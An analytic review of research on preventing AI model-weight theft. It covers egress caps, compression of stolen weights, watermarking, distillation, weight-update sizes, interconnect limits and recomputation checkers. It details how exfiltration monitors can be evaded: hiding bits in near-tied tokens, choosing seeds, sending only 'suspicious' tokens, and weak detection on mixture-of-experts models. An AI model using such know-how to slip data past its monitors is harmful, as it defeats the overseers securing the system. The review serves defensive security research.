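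Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues looked at problems that Opus solved and Haiku did not. After receiving ten answers from Opus, Haiku solved between 23% and 72% of these problems on easier tests and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems. Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions without help from Opus. Compared with those results, the answers from Opus changed the share of problems solved by between −4 and +9 percentage points across the eight tests. Most of the improvement therefore came from making Haiku check its work, which it could have done without receiving any bits.

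Ten bits can select one of at most 1,024 answers, so the small model must already be able to produce a good one. If it lacks a necessary fact, yes-or-no answers are unlikely to supply it. Asking 100 questions instead of ten helped little. Rinberg says the method is not ready for real use and suggests falling back on ordinary compression when it fails. That fallback limits the benefit. If the ten answers were enough for 30% of replies and the other 70% were compressed to a tenth of their size, the data sent would average about 7% of its original size. A theft would then take 14 days, not 250.

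Compressing text at the exit also allows a cap that ordinary replies stay under but replies full of stolen data exceed. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief can hide up to 5 bits in each word of a reply, where a word takes up about 40 bits. Compressed to a tenth of its size, an ordinary word takes up only about 4 bits, and no compression method can fit 5 random hidden bits into 4.

### Compressing the stolen weights

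Thieves can also compress the weights they steal. A company that compresses a model to make it cheaper to run needs the smaller version to work immediately, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later by training it further on public text. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller a stolen model could be made if it were repaired this way.

In their scenario, an attacker has broken into the servers that run a model for the public and can read the weights, which no special hardware protects. The company inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide pieces of the weights inside normal replies to fake customers. The time this takes, in days, is

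T = (M × c) / (E × N × s).

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits each customer receives per day, N is the number of fake customers, and s is the fraction of each reply that can carry hidden data.

Brown and colleagues chose figures to resemble an attack on GPT-4: 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, up to 200,000 fake accounts, and up to a tenth of each reply carrying hidden data. They assumed the thief could compress the weights to 1/32 of their size. At those upper limits, the formula gives the following times.

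| What each customer receives per day | Without compression | With weights at 1/32 of their size |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus half an hour of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus half an hour of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The theft takes 6,000 days in the first row but 29 hours in the earlier table, although the model and the amount of text are the same. The earlier figure assumes that the thief takes over all outgoing traffic. Here the thief controls 0.2% of the accounts and uses a tenth of what they receive, or one part in 5,000 of the traffic. Forcing thieves to hide therefore slows them down far more than a cap does, but a cap still limits them if they stop hiding.

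The results depend heavily on compressing the weights to 1/32 of their original size, which is more compression than the experiments fully support. The main experiment used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. After being compressed from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and then repaired with further training, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives about 25%. The original scored 56.5%. The repair used 1 billion tokens of text, around 0.01% of the amount in the original training. A model with random weights that received the same repair training scored no better than guessing, so the ability came from the compressed weights.

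Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The exam score also understates the damage to the repaired model. Its error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the probability it gave the correct next token fell by about a third on average. At 0.58 bits per weight, the tested level closest to 1/32, the exam score dropped to 48.4%.

The method did worse on Qwen2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that scored 70.5% before compression:

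- At 3.01 bits per weight, it scored 65.5%.
- At 2.26 bits, it scored 61.2%.
- At 1.5 bits, it scored 48.5%.

At the first two levels, an existing method designed for running models efficiently did about as well. At 1.5 bits, the stolen copy was worse than the smaller Qwen model at 2.03 bits per weight, which scored 55.5% and took up less than a third as much space. This may be partly because the 7-billion-weight model received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much. A patient thief could train it for longer, but the paper doesn't show how much that would help.

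Larger models might still be easier to compress. Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B's 70 billion weights 160-fold, to 0.1 bits each, and found that the restored values stayed close to the originals. But they lacked the computing power to test the restored model, and small errors across so many weights could add up to make it useless. They write in the abstract that attackers could achieve 16- to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", but the experiments with working models support about 14-fold for one small model and much less for a larger one.

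Even 14-fold compression would undo most of what a defender gains from compressing text. Take the owner of a 1 TB model who compresses 1 TB of daily output to a tenth of its size and sets the cap at 100 GB. The fastest theft now takes 10 days instead of one. If the thief can store each weight in 1.15 bits, the time depends on how the owner stored them:

| Bits per weight in the original | Size after the thief's compression | Time behind a 100 GB-a-day cap |
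|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72 GB | 17 hours |
| 8 | 144 GB | 1.4 days |
| 4 | 288 GB | 2.9 days |

Companies often run their models at 8 or 4 bits per weight, so the lower rows are probably more realistic. The evidence for the defender's compression is stronger than the evidence for the thief's. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured the defender's tenfold reduction on real conversations, and it loses no information. The thief's compression loses some of the model's ability, and its success on frontier models is a guess. The thief must also run the compression on the victim's servers, where someone might notice the extra work. Brown and colleagues left that work out of their calculation.

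### Making weights harder to steal or easier to trace

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that change the weights. The first is to train the model so that its weights have fewer patterns for compression to exploit. They found that a thief stealing a small Qwen model trained this way would need 3% to 10% more bits for the same accuracy, which would extend a 10-day theft to at most 11 days.

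The second defence keeps changing the weights without changing what the model does. If a model multiplies a number by 0.5 and then by 0.2, it gets the same result with 1.0 and 0.1. A company could rearrange its weights in a similar way at regular intervals, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker who knows about the defence can convert the pieces back to a common form. They restored one part of a model to working order with a few dozen steps of training. Restoring all the parts together was much harder, so the defence might still slow a thief down.

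They consider the third defence, forensic watermarking, the most promising. The owner makes tiny changes to many weights that together encode a 128-bit label with the time and place where that copy was running. FedComm uses the same principle to hide a message, but here the owner is the sender. If a stolen model turns up, the owner can read the label to find out which data centre it came from and when, which may help to fix the security gap or bring a court case.

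Adding the label to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single processor. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the hidden bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole label. Brown and colleagues did not test whether a thief could remove the watermark on purpose. They also do not report testing it against the attack in their own paper, which compresses the weights to about a fourteenth of their size and then trains them on roughly 800 times as much text as the watermark test used. If the watermark does not survive that attack, it cannot identify thieves who use it.

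A watermark doesn't prevent theft, and the owner can read it only with access to the stolen weights. The owner might get that access if a criminal sells the model or puts it online, but wouldn't if a government kept it on its own computers.

### Copying a model without its weights

Outsiders can also copy much of what a model can do without touching its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In September 2026, US agencies also warned about copying through a model's outputs.

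An egress cap does not stop distillation, because the cap has to let through the answers being copied. The volume is also small. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens at 2 bytes each, the total was 32 GB, or about 3% of Rinberg's estimate of OpenAI's daily output. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report says that around 10,000 transcripts are enough for a successful attack if they bring a real improvement in a risky skill such as hacking.

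Anthropic's defence is to have a small model shorten and reword the text in which Claude explains its steps, so that the answers are less useful for training. In the company's tests, this clearly reduced what a copier gained in programming and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The report calls the defence "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around it.

Distillation usually produces a weaker model than the original, so the weights are still worth stealing. Two incidents in 2026 show how outsiders can gain access to a powerful model without taking its weights. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In June, the US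 government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had accessed one of them, Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) attributes this to an anonymous source who spoke to Semafor and described access to the model, not theft of its weights.

We can't tell from these cases how often thieves try to take weights, or whether any have succeeded. A company may not notice a theft, and one that does has reasons to keep quiet. The August report, as rud.is describes it, predicts that stealing weights will become more attractive by comparison as companies check their customers more strictly and make distillation harder.

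## How much data honest weight updates need

A site that sends out only text can work under a low cap on outbound data, but one that takes part in training also has to send gradients or weights, which can be as large as the model itself. How much a cap protects such a site therefore depends on how small its honest updates can be. In 2026 several research groups made one kind of update up to a hundred times smaller.

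### Why ordinary training moves so much data

Large models train on thousands of chips at once. Usually, groups of chips hold identical copies of the model and work on different examples. After every step, the groups average their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. Each group therefore has to send and receive a list with one number for every weight in the model.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculate how much data honest updates need for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per entry, its gradient is about 1.34 TB. If a step takes 10 seconds, each group sends and receives about 270 GB every second.

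Answering customers takes far less data than training. A group of 72 chips running the same model produces up to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At 2 bytes per token, that is 1.4 MB per second for the whole group, and the group doesn't need to exchange anything with other copies of the model. Training therefore moves almost 200,000 times as much data.

Ordinary training is far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes an upload speed of 60 megabits per second and 32-bit gradients for a model of this size. Under those assumptions, each exchange would take 8 days, and a full training run of about 235,000 exchanges would take 5,000 years.

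### Training alone for many steps

*DiLoCo* cuts the number of exchanges by letting each site train alone for several hundred steps. The sites then average their pseudo-gradients. Each pseudo-gradient is the shared starting weights minus the site's new weights.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 at two sites, and after 500 steps it is 0.56 at one and 0.60 at the other. The pseudo-gradients are −0.06 and −0.10, and their average is −0.08. The simplest rule subtracts the full average from the shared weight, which gives 0.58. DiLoCo's rule also has momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Both sites then start again from the new shared weight.

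In the main experiment, eight groups of machines trained a model with 150 million weights and exchanged pseudo-gradients every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures the error in predicting text, so lower is better). Exchanging gradients at every step, with the same amount of computing and data, gave 15.30. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50.

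The largest model in those tests had 400 million weights, tiny by current standards, and the method gets less efficient as more sites join. Epoch AI calculates from later experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. A simple extrapolation suggests 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre.

DiLoCo makes exchanges less frequent but not smaller. A site training a 671-billion-weight model would still send 1.34 TB per exchange at 16 bits per entry. If exchanges are 500 steps apart and each step takes 10 seconds, that averages 268 MB per second. Later versions also shrink each exchange by rounding the entries heavily or sending only the largest ones. Each site adds what it leaves out to its next update. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that compressing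 Covenant-72B's exchanges 146-fold caused negligible loss of quality.

### Sending new weights to practice machines

Reinforcement learning creates a different kind of traffic. The model writes many answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes so much computing that developers often give the job to separate machines, called practice machines here. In INTELLECT-2, a training run by the company Prime Intellect, more than 800 machines helped train a model with 32 billion weights. The practice machines used four times as much computing power as the trainer.

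The practice machines send text to the trainer, and the trainer sends back new weights. It has to send them often, because answers from an old version of the model are a poor guide to how the current one should change. In the synchronous systems that *When Shards Fly* (2026) describes, all the machines wait until the slowest practice machine has installed the new version. Other systems let the practice machines fall a few versions behind so that none of them has to wait.

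The simplest approach is to send every weight each time. This is quick inside a data centre with fast links. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* describes a way to send Kimi K2, which takes up about 1 TB, in 7.2 seconds instead of 53. Sending every weight is slow over the internet, where INTELLECT-2 needed an average of 14 minutes to send out each 62 GB version.

For a restricted site, the location of the practice machines matters as much as the size of the updates. If the trainer is inside and the practice machines are outside, every new version of the model has to leave the site.

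### Most stored weights do not change in a step

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, compared the weights that practice machines use before and after each step of reinforcement learning. About 99% were identical, and even in the steps that changed the most weights, more than 98% were. This held for five models from three families, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

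The cause is rounding. The gradients do not explain this, since about 99% of their entries were not zero. The trainer keeps a master copy of the weights at 32 bits each, but the model runs on a 16-bit copy in a format called BF16, which has only 7 bits for a number's significant digits instead of 23.

BF16 values near 0.01, a typical size for a weight, are about 0.00006 apart. A training step in these experiments usually moved a weight by no more than about 0.000003. The master copy records that change, but the rounded copy usually stays the same. A weight that starts in the middle of its rounding interval needs about ten steps in the same direction before the rounded value changes.

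More generally, a step tends to disappear in rounding if it is smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, was 0.000003. Weights larger than 256 times that, or about 0.0008, therefore rarely change in a single step, and between 95% and 98% of the weights in the five models were larger. Many of the smaller weights also stayed the same, partly because successive steps pushed them in opposite directions.

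Miahi and Belilovsky's system, PULSE, sends a patch that lists only the positions of the changed weights and their new values. For a model with 7 billion weights, this cuts each update from 14 GB to about 140 MB. In live runs over the public internet, patches averaged 108 MB. At a learning rate three times as high, which changes more weights, the system's default compression made updates 79 times smaller on average, which would be about 180 MB for the same model.

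Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found the same effect in models with 8 to 671 billion weights. Their calculation of the savings is simple. A full update takes 2 bytes for every weight. A patch takes 6 bytes for every changed weight, 4 for its position and 2 for its value. If a share ρ of the weights has changed, the patch is smaller by a factor of

2 / (6ρ) = 1 / (3ρ).

With ρ = 0.62%, as in the 30-billion-weight model, the saving is 54-fold. Storing the gaps between positions instead of the positions, and compressing the values, reduces the data to about 3.2 bytes per changed weight and raises the saving to about 100-fold. Across the four models studied, the saving was 32- to 54-fold before this compression and 60- to 101-fold after it.

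Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AReaL-DTE*, report smaller savings. Up to 2% of the weights changed between versions in their tests, and they compared their patches with full files that they had also compressed.

| System | Weights in the model | Full update | Smaller update | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE, live runs | 7 billion | 14 GB | 108 MB | 130-fold |
| SparseRL-Sync, before compression | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 31 GB | 43-fold |
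| AReaL-DTE | 30 billion | 44.5 GB | 2.5–2.9 GB | 16-fold |
| PULSE for DiLoCo-style exchanges | 7 billion | 30.5 GB | 1.77 GB | 17-fold |

The last row is for several trainers that work separately for eight steps and then exchange pseudo-gradients. Each sends only the entries large enough to change a rounded weight and saves the rest for later rounds. Models trained this way ended up performing about as well as those trained with ordinary DiLoCo.

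### When the saving disappears

The saving depends on how precisely the practice machines store their weights. Hu and colleagues measured the share of weights that changed between versions of the same 30-billion-weight model in four formats:

| Format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| FP16 (16 bits, with more digits than BF16) | 2.4% |
| BF16 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

The saving from patches also depends on a low learning rate. Reinforcement learning needs a low rate because training became unstable in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests when the rate rose above about 0.000005. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, uses rates 100 to 1,000 times higher, so patches would save much less there. The analysis assumes an optimiser like Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into steps. Adam keeps the size of each step close to the learning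 rate however large the gradient is. Miahi and Belilovsky warn that the saving may not carry over to other optimisers.

Small changes also add up, so the share of unchanged weights falls over a longer run. It was still above 98% after eight steps. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) compares released models with 7 to 8 billion weights before and after an entire stage of reinforcement learning or a related method. Between 26% and 79% of their stored weights were unchanged.

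LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, are an exception. Nearly every weight in an adapter changes at each update, so Hu and colleagues' system sends adapters in full. These files can be large. One adapter for a model with only 1.7 billion weights took up 139.5 MB, about as much as a PULSE patch for a model four times as large.

*Train High, Ship Low* (Li, Ju and Voigt, 2026) describes another way to shrink updates to that adapter. The trainer sends a heavily compressed gradient, and each practice machine uses it to repeat the trainer's step on its own copy. This cut each update to 2.3 MB, or 1.6% of the adapter's size. On logic puzzles, the model found the right answer within four attempts 81.6% of the time, compared with 83.2% when the trainer sent the whole adapter.

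### The authorised stream is a copy of the model

A practice machine that has the old weights and receives a PULSE patch ends up with exactly the trainer's new BF16 weights. The patch contains new values rather than differences, so the machine overwrites the old ones, and rounding errors don't build up over a long series of patches. In the live runs, a checksum confirmed an exact match after every transfer. Hu and colleagues also compared the results of patches and full updates at every exchange over 500 training steps and found them identical.

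A thief who has the starting checkpoint can get the trained model from honest updates alone (see the first section). The copy is exact if the patches are lossless, and it can be exact even with lossy compression. In Li and colleagues' system, the trainer also applies the compressed gradient, so the practice machines hold the same adapter as the trainer.

This causes no harm in an open project. The live PULSE runs started from public models, and anonymous volunteers ran the practice machines. If the model is secret, every practice machine needs the same protection as the trainer. Encryption stops someone listening on the line, but not someone who has broken into a practice machine, which has to decrypt the patches to use them.

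A thief who records the patches but lacks the starting checkpoint gets much less, because each patch covers around 1% of the weights and later patches often cover the same ones again. In Hu and colleagues' 30-billion-weight model, about three quarters of the positions in the tenth update had already appeared in earlier updates. Keeping the base model secret therefore gives a company some protection.

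PULSE's normal routine removes that protection because the trainer publishes a complete checkpoint every 50 updates, so that new machines can join and others can recover from errors. Over 50 updates, it uploads 14 GB for the checkpoint and about 5.4 GB of patches, so nearly three quarters of the outgoing data is a complete copy of the model. A thief who records that copy no longer needs an earlier checkpoint.

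### Setting a cap for updates

Suppose a restricted site trains a model with 7 billion weights and sends a 140 MB patch every six minutes, about as often as in the live PULSE runs. It publishes no complete checkpoints, and a cap limits its outgoing link to 1 MB per second.

Each patch takes 140 seconds to send. A complete, uncompressed 14 GB copy of the model would take at least 14,000 seconds, or just under four hours, so the link could carry six copies in a day. An actual theft could take longer. The honest patches already use 140 seconds out of every 360, so a thief who left them alone would have 220 seconds in each six-minute period and would need about 6.4 hours.

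The site can remove the spare capacity by lowering the cap to 140 MB per six minutes, or about 0.39 MB per second. But at that rate, 100 patches still add up to 14 GB, the size of the full model, in ten hours.

To use all of that capacity, a thief would have to replace the patches with stolen data. The practice machines would then reject the patches or run a broken model, and either would attract attention quickly. Patches that still work have much less room for hidden data. The ten-hour figure therefore also assumes the link's full capacity, and a theft through working patches would take longer.

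The size of the model makes no difference to this limit. If each update is a fraction f of the model's size and the site sends one every T hours, a cap that just allows the updates also allows a full model's worth of data every

T / f hours.

With f = 1/100 and T = 0.1, stealing the model takes ten hours whether it is 14 GB or 1 TB. When a site sends out only text, a larger model takes longer to steal because the amount of text doesn't grow with the model. Honest weight updates do grow with the model, so the defender loses that advantage.

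Smaller or less frequent updates do slow a leak. If the same site sent all its weights every six minutes, the cap would have to allow a complete copy out in six minutes. Sending patches instead makes that minimum time a hundred times longer. For Hu and colleagues' 671-billion-weight model, 43 uncompressed patches hold as much data as the full model. With ordinary DiLoCo, a single exchange is enough, because a 32-bit pseudo-gradient is twice the size of a 16-bit model.

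A site can also limit the total data sent during a training run. If it expects to send only 30 patches, it can stop all transfers after 4.2 GB, which is less than a third of the model. Checking the size of each patch is also useful, since patches in the live runs stayed close to 108 MB. But a dishonest trainer could change the values in a patch without making it larger.

### Limits on links between chips

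Sarbakysh and Moskvin want to use limits on data traffic for a different purpose, to check that countries keep an agreement not to train large new AI models. Each government would need evidence that the other side's chips are only serving customers. An interconnect limit caps the traffic between groups of chips inside a data centre, so each group can serve customers but the groups cannot train a large model together. Kulp and colleagues proposed this kind of limit in 2024. The inspector only has to measure the amount of data, not read it, so the owner reveals few secrets.

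To test this, Sarbakysh and Moskvin connected two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each and measured the traffic between them.

| Task | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2–3 GB per second |
| DiLoCo, set to exchange every 500 steps | None most of the time, with bursts of 150–200 MB per second |
| Answering in text | About 10 KB per second |
| Making images | Peaks of about 700 KB per second |
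| Making short videos | Below 1 MB per second, with long gaps between bursts |

An alarm set at 1 MB per second separated training from the other tasks. It also caught DiLoCo, even though DiLoCo cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. A second alarm would go off if more than 2 GB crossed the link in an hour.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest a hard limit of 1 MB per second, which they say would keep forbidden training from finishing in a reasonable time. That is convincing for ordinary training, since 10 TB would take 116 days to cross the link. It is less convincing for DiLoCo at this small scale, where 100 GB would take only about 28 hours, so the alarm is more useful than the limit in that case.

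The limit also leaves little room for honest work. Image generation came close to it, and loading the model onto the chips exceeded it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip group serving DeepSeek-R1 would need 1.4 MB per second. They accept that inspectors would have to adjust the limit to each data centre and its work.

The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. The monitoring software runs on computers that belong to the company under inspection, so the company could easily falsify the results. The software takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so it can miss short bursts, and it doesn't watch every possible connection. The tests used four chips and small models, a much smaller scale than a real data centre. The limit also doesn't affect training that fits inside one group of chips.

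The DiLoCo test was also basic and did not include the kind of compression that Covenant-72B used. Rahman simulated large training runs over connections of 100 megabits per second (12.5 MB per second) between groups of chips, each too small to require registration under a proposed international agreement. Reaching 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU applies extra rules to AI models, cost about three times as much as in a single data centre. An interconnect limit would therefore have to be well below ordinary internet speeds, as the one in the experiment is. Rahman recommends not relying on network traffic alone, and suggests tracking chips, using whistleblowing and financial checks to protect against evasion, and registering groups of chips by their memory as well as their processing power.

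Sarbakysh and Moskvin left reinforcement learning and LoRA for future work, and the newer synchronisation methods make both more pressing. The live PULSE runs sent 108 MB about every six minutes, or 0.3 MB per second on average. That is below both the 1 MB per second limit and the hourly threshold, although each patch might still set off an alarm if it arrived in a burst. Li and colleagues' adapter updates were only 2.3 MB. For the largest models, the limit remains a serious obstacle to reinforcement learning that changes all the weights. Hu and colleagues' 31 GB patch would take 8.6 hours to cross a 1 MB per second link, and training usually needs hundreds of such patches.

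An exception for loading models could weaken even that obstacle. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts above the limit, since a company has to load a model before it can serve customers. But a trainer sending new weights to practice machines also looks like a company loading a model, because the data flow in only one direction. Their stricter alternative is to send the weights first to a server that the inspector trusts, which checks that the chips are allowed to receive them. The inspector would then have to approve each new version as well as count the bytes.

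## Recomputing outputs to limit hidden data

A data cap restricts a legitimate weight update and a file of stolen records equally if they are the same size. A checker can tell them apart by repeating the computation that should have produced the data and comparing the results. Rinberg and colleagues developed this approach for servers that answer customers, where a thief who controls the server might hide pieces of the model's weights in replies to an accomplice.

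A trusted system records every prompt and reply, along with the random seed, a number from which the server derives all its random choices. A separate computer reruns a random sample of these records with a trusted copy of the model. It flags tokens that an honest server would have been unlikely to produce, and security staff investigate.

The check relies on the seed. For each position in a reply, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. In the method that Rinberg and colleagues tested, the program adds a random number generated from the seed to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get the same token.

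Checking a reply takes less work than writing it. The checker feeds the whole recorded reply through the model in one pass, which uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than producing one token at a time. A mismatch at one token doesn't affect the comparison of later tokens, because the checker continues from the token the server actually sent.

### Why honest runs differ

Rounding can make a total depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. But if the computer adds −65,504 and 1 first, the result is −65,503, which this format can't represent, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the total is 0.

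AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel. The order of addition affects rounding, and it can depend on the type of chip and on how many requests the server is handling at once. Suppose the totals for the next word are 3.412 for "happy", 3.409 for "glad" and 2.700 for "pleased". If rounding can shift each total by 0.005, an honest server might produce either of the first two words, but not "pleased".

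Rinberg and colleagues requested 1,000 replies from OpenAI's 4o-mini with the same prompt and seed. About 95% of the points in these replies had only one continuation, and nearly all the others had two. The true share with one continuation may be lower, since a point that only one reply reached can't show a second. With Llama-3.1-8B on their own computers, 99.8% of points had a single continuation. Much of the variation therefore comes from how a company runs its servers, and the company can reduce it.

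### How much a thief can still hide

If the checker would accept any of k tokens at some position, the thief's choice among them can carry at most log₂ k bits. That is 0 bits where only one token is acceptable and 1 bit where two are nearly tied. A 500-token reply with ten such ties could carry at most 10 bits, however the thief encodes the data. Without the check, each token could carry about 16 bits, and the whole reply about 8,000.

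The experiments used four open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, a small Qwen1.5 model and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 500 prompts from real conversations. In the Qwen3 model, about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens still received the worst possible score, so Rinberg and colleagues divided unlikely tokens into two groups. A token is "suspicious" if it was among the model's top choices before the program added the random numbers, and "dangerous" if it was further down the list. With a cut-off of eight, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits.

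For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the maximum amount of data a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB of text a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The arithmetic is correct, but it starts from the generous assumption that the thief can send any token at all, which would produce gibberish that a simple filter could catch. A thief whose replies have to read naturally can hide less data to begin with. If that thief could hide 5 bits in each word, as Brown and colleagues assumed, the reduction would be closer to 50-fold.

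The 0.5% figure also assumes that suspicious tokens stay rare. A thief who sent only suspicious tokens could hide up to 3 bits in each one without triggering a "dangerous" alarm. The limit therefore holds only if somebody notices that suspicious tokens have become more common.

Rinberg and colleagues report the false-positive rate inconsistently. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1% of honest tokens, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² %, or 0.01%. The paper's graphs use percentages, so 0.01% is probably right. At that rate, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain a false positive, compared with almost all of them at 1%.

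### What the proofs cover

In the most general proof, the thief tries to send a string of n random bits, and both the thief and the accomplice may know the seed. If the checker would accept M different replies, the accomplice recovers the whole string with probability at most M / 2ⁿ, regardless of their computing power or the code they use. With 1,024 acceptable replies, a 20-bit message gets through with probability at most 1 in 1,024.

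The same theorem also limits the false-alarm rate, but this limit has no practical use. It falls below 100% only when the threshold is so loose that the limit on hidden data exceeds what every possible reply could carry. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be measured.

Two further theorems assume that the accomplice doesn't know the seed. They also make the simplifying assumption that every position has either one or two acceptable tokens, and the paper estimates that 98% have one and 2% have two. One of the theorems limits the leak to about 0.02 bits per token, as long as the thief has little time to search for replies in which unusually many positions have two acceptable tokens.

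The other theorem covers a stricter system, in which the server must commit to each token before it receives the random numbers for the next. Rinberg and colleagues describe this limit as the stronger one, but with the same estimates their formula gives 0.86 bits per token, over 40 times the first theorem's limit. The formula seems to treat a token outside the thief's control as always carrying the wrong bit, which an accomplice could reverse to recover the right one. Treating the bit as random instead gives about 0.0003 bits per token. Either way, a thief might find prompts that produce more ties than the estimates allow for, a question Rinberg and colleagues leave open.

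All the limits depend on some conditions:

- The checker runs the right code and cannot itself leak much data.
- The records are complete, and nobody can alter them.
- The thief can't predict which replies the checker will examine.
- The thief can't choose the seed. Each seed leads to a perfectly honest reply, so the choice of seed could carry a message that no rerun would detect.
- No information leaves by other routes, such as the timing of replies.

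The method also can't stop a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted copy would do the same.

If these conditions hold, the checker needs only a small random sample of replies. When 1% of replies contain stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

### Slow leaks

A mismatch in one reply is weak evidence of hidden data, since honest servers produce mismatches too. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) therefore combines evidence from many replies. Its monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when a reply contains mismatches that rounding would rarely cause, and may fall slightly otherwise.

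For an honest server, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a game that is fair or favors the house. The chance of reaching $200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the game lasts. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200, and after allowing for calibration errors, the chance that an honest server ever sets it off is at most 1%. This guarantee requires a trusted period for measuring the normal mismatch rate, and it may fail if the company changes its software or customers start asking different kinds of questions.

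Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two kinds of thief. The first didn't know the seed, so many of its mismatches were too large to come from rounding. The monitor caught it every time, typically within 6 to 14 replies, with no false alarms. The second knew the seed and changed a token only where the top two totals were nearly tied. The table shows how often the monitor caught this thief within 250 replies, at the highest leak rate tested on each model.

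| Model | Honest tokens that differed | Honest replies with a difference | Leak rate, bits per token | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 0.046 | 2% |

The monitor failed on the two models whose recomputed outputs most often differed from the originals when no data was hidden. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, and a tiny rounding difference may change which parts are used. Four models are too few to show whether this design is the cause.

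At 0.030 bits per token, stealing 1 TB of data through 1 TB of text a day would take about a year and a half, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only around 30 replies.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried a simpler alarm that goes off at the first "dangerous" token. It never caught the thief who lacked the seed, because all of that thief's mismatches were only "suspicious". It also went off in nearly every set of 250 honest replies, which is unsurprising because each set contains roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce several false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues had left it to operators to decide how to combine the scores, so this alarm's failure doesn't count against their limit on hidden data.

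### Repeating a training run

A checker inside a restricted site could rerun training steps in the same way, but rounding errors build up in training because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, ran the same training on three types of Nvidia chip, with the same data order and random seed. The differences between the resulting models grew steadily.

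One response is to accept results that are close enough to the recomputed ones. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, the trainer saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier reruns steps between them and allows for small differences. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describe ways to forge such a record with less computation than honest training requires.

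Proof-of-learning is a way for trainers to show that they did the training they claim. Even if nobody can forge the record, the verifier's tolerance for small differences between recomputed and reported weights leaves room for hidden data. If the verifier would accept any of four values for each weight, ten million weights could carry 20 million bits, an eighth of what they could carry at 16 bits each with no check.

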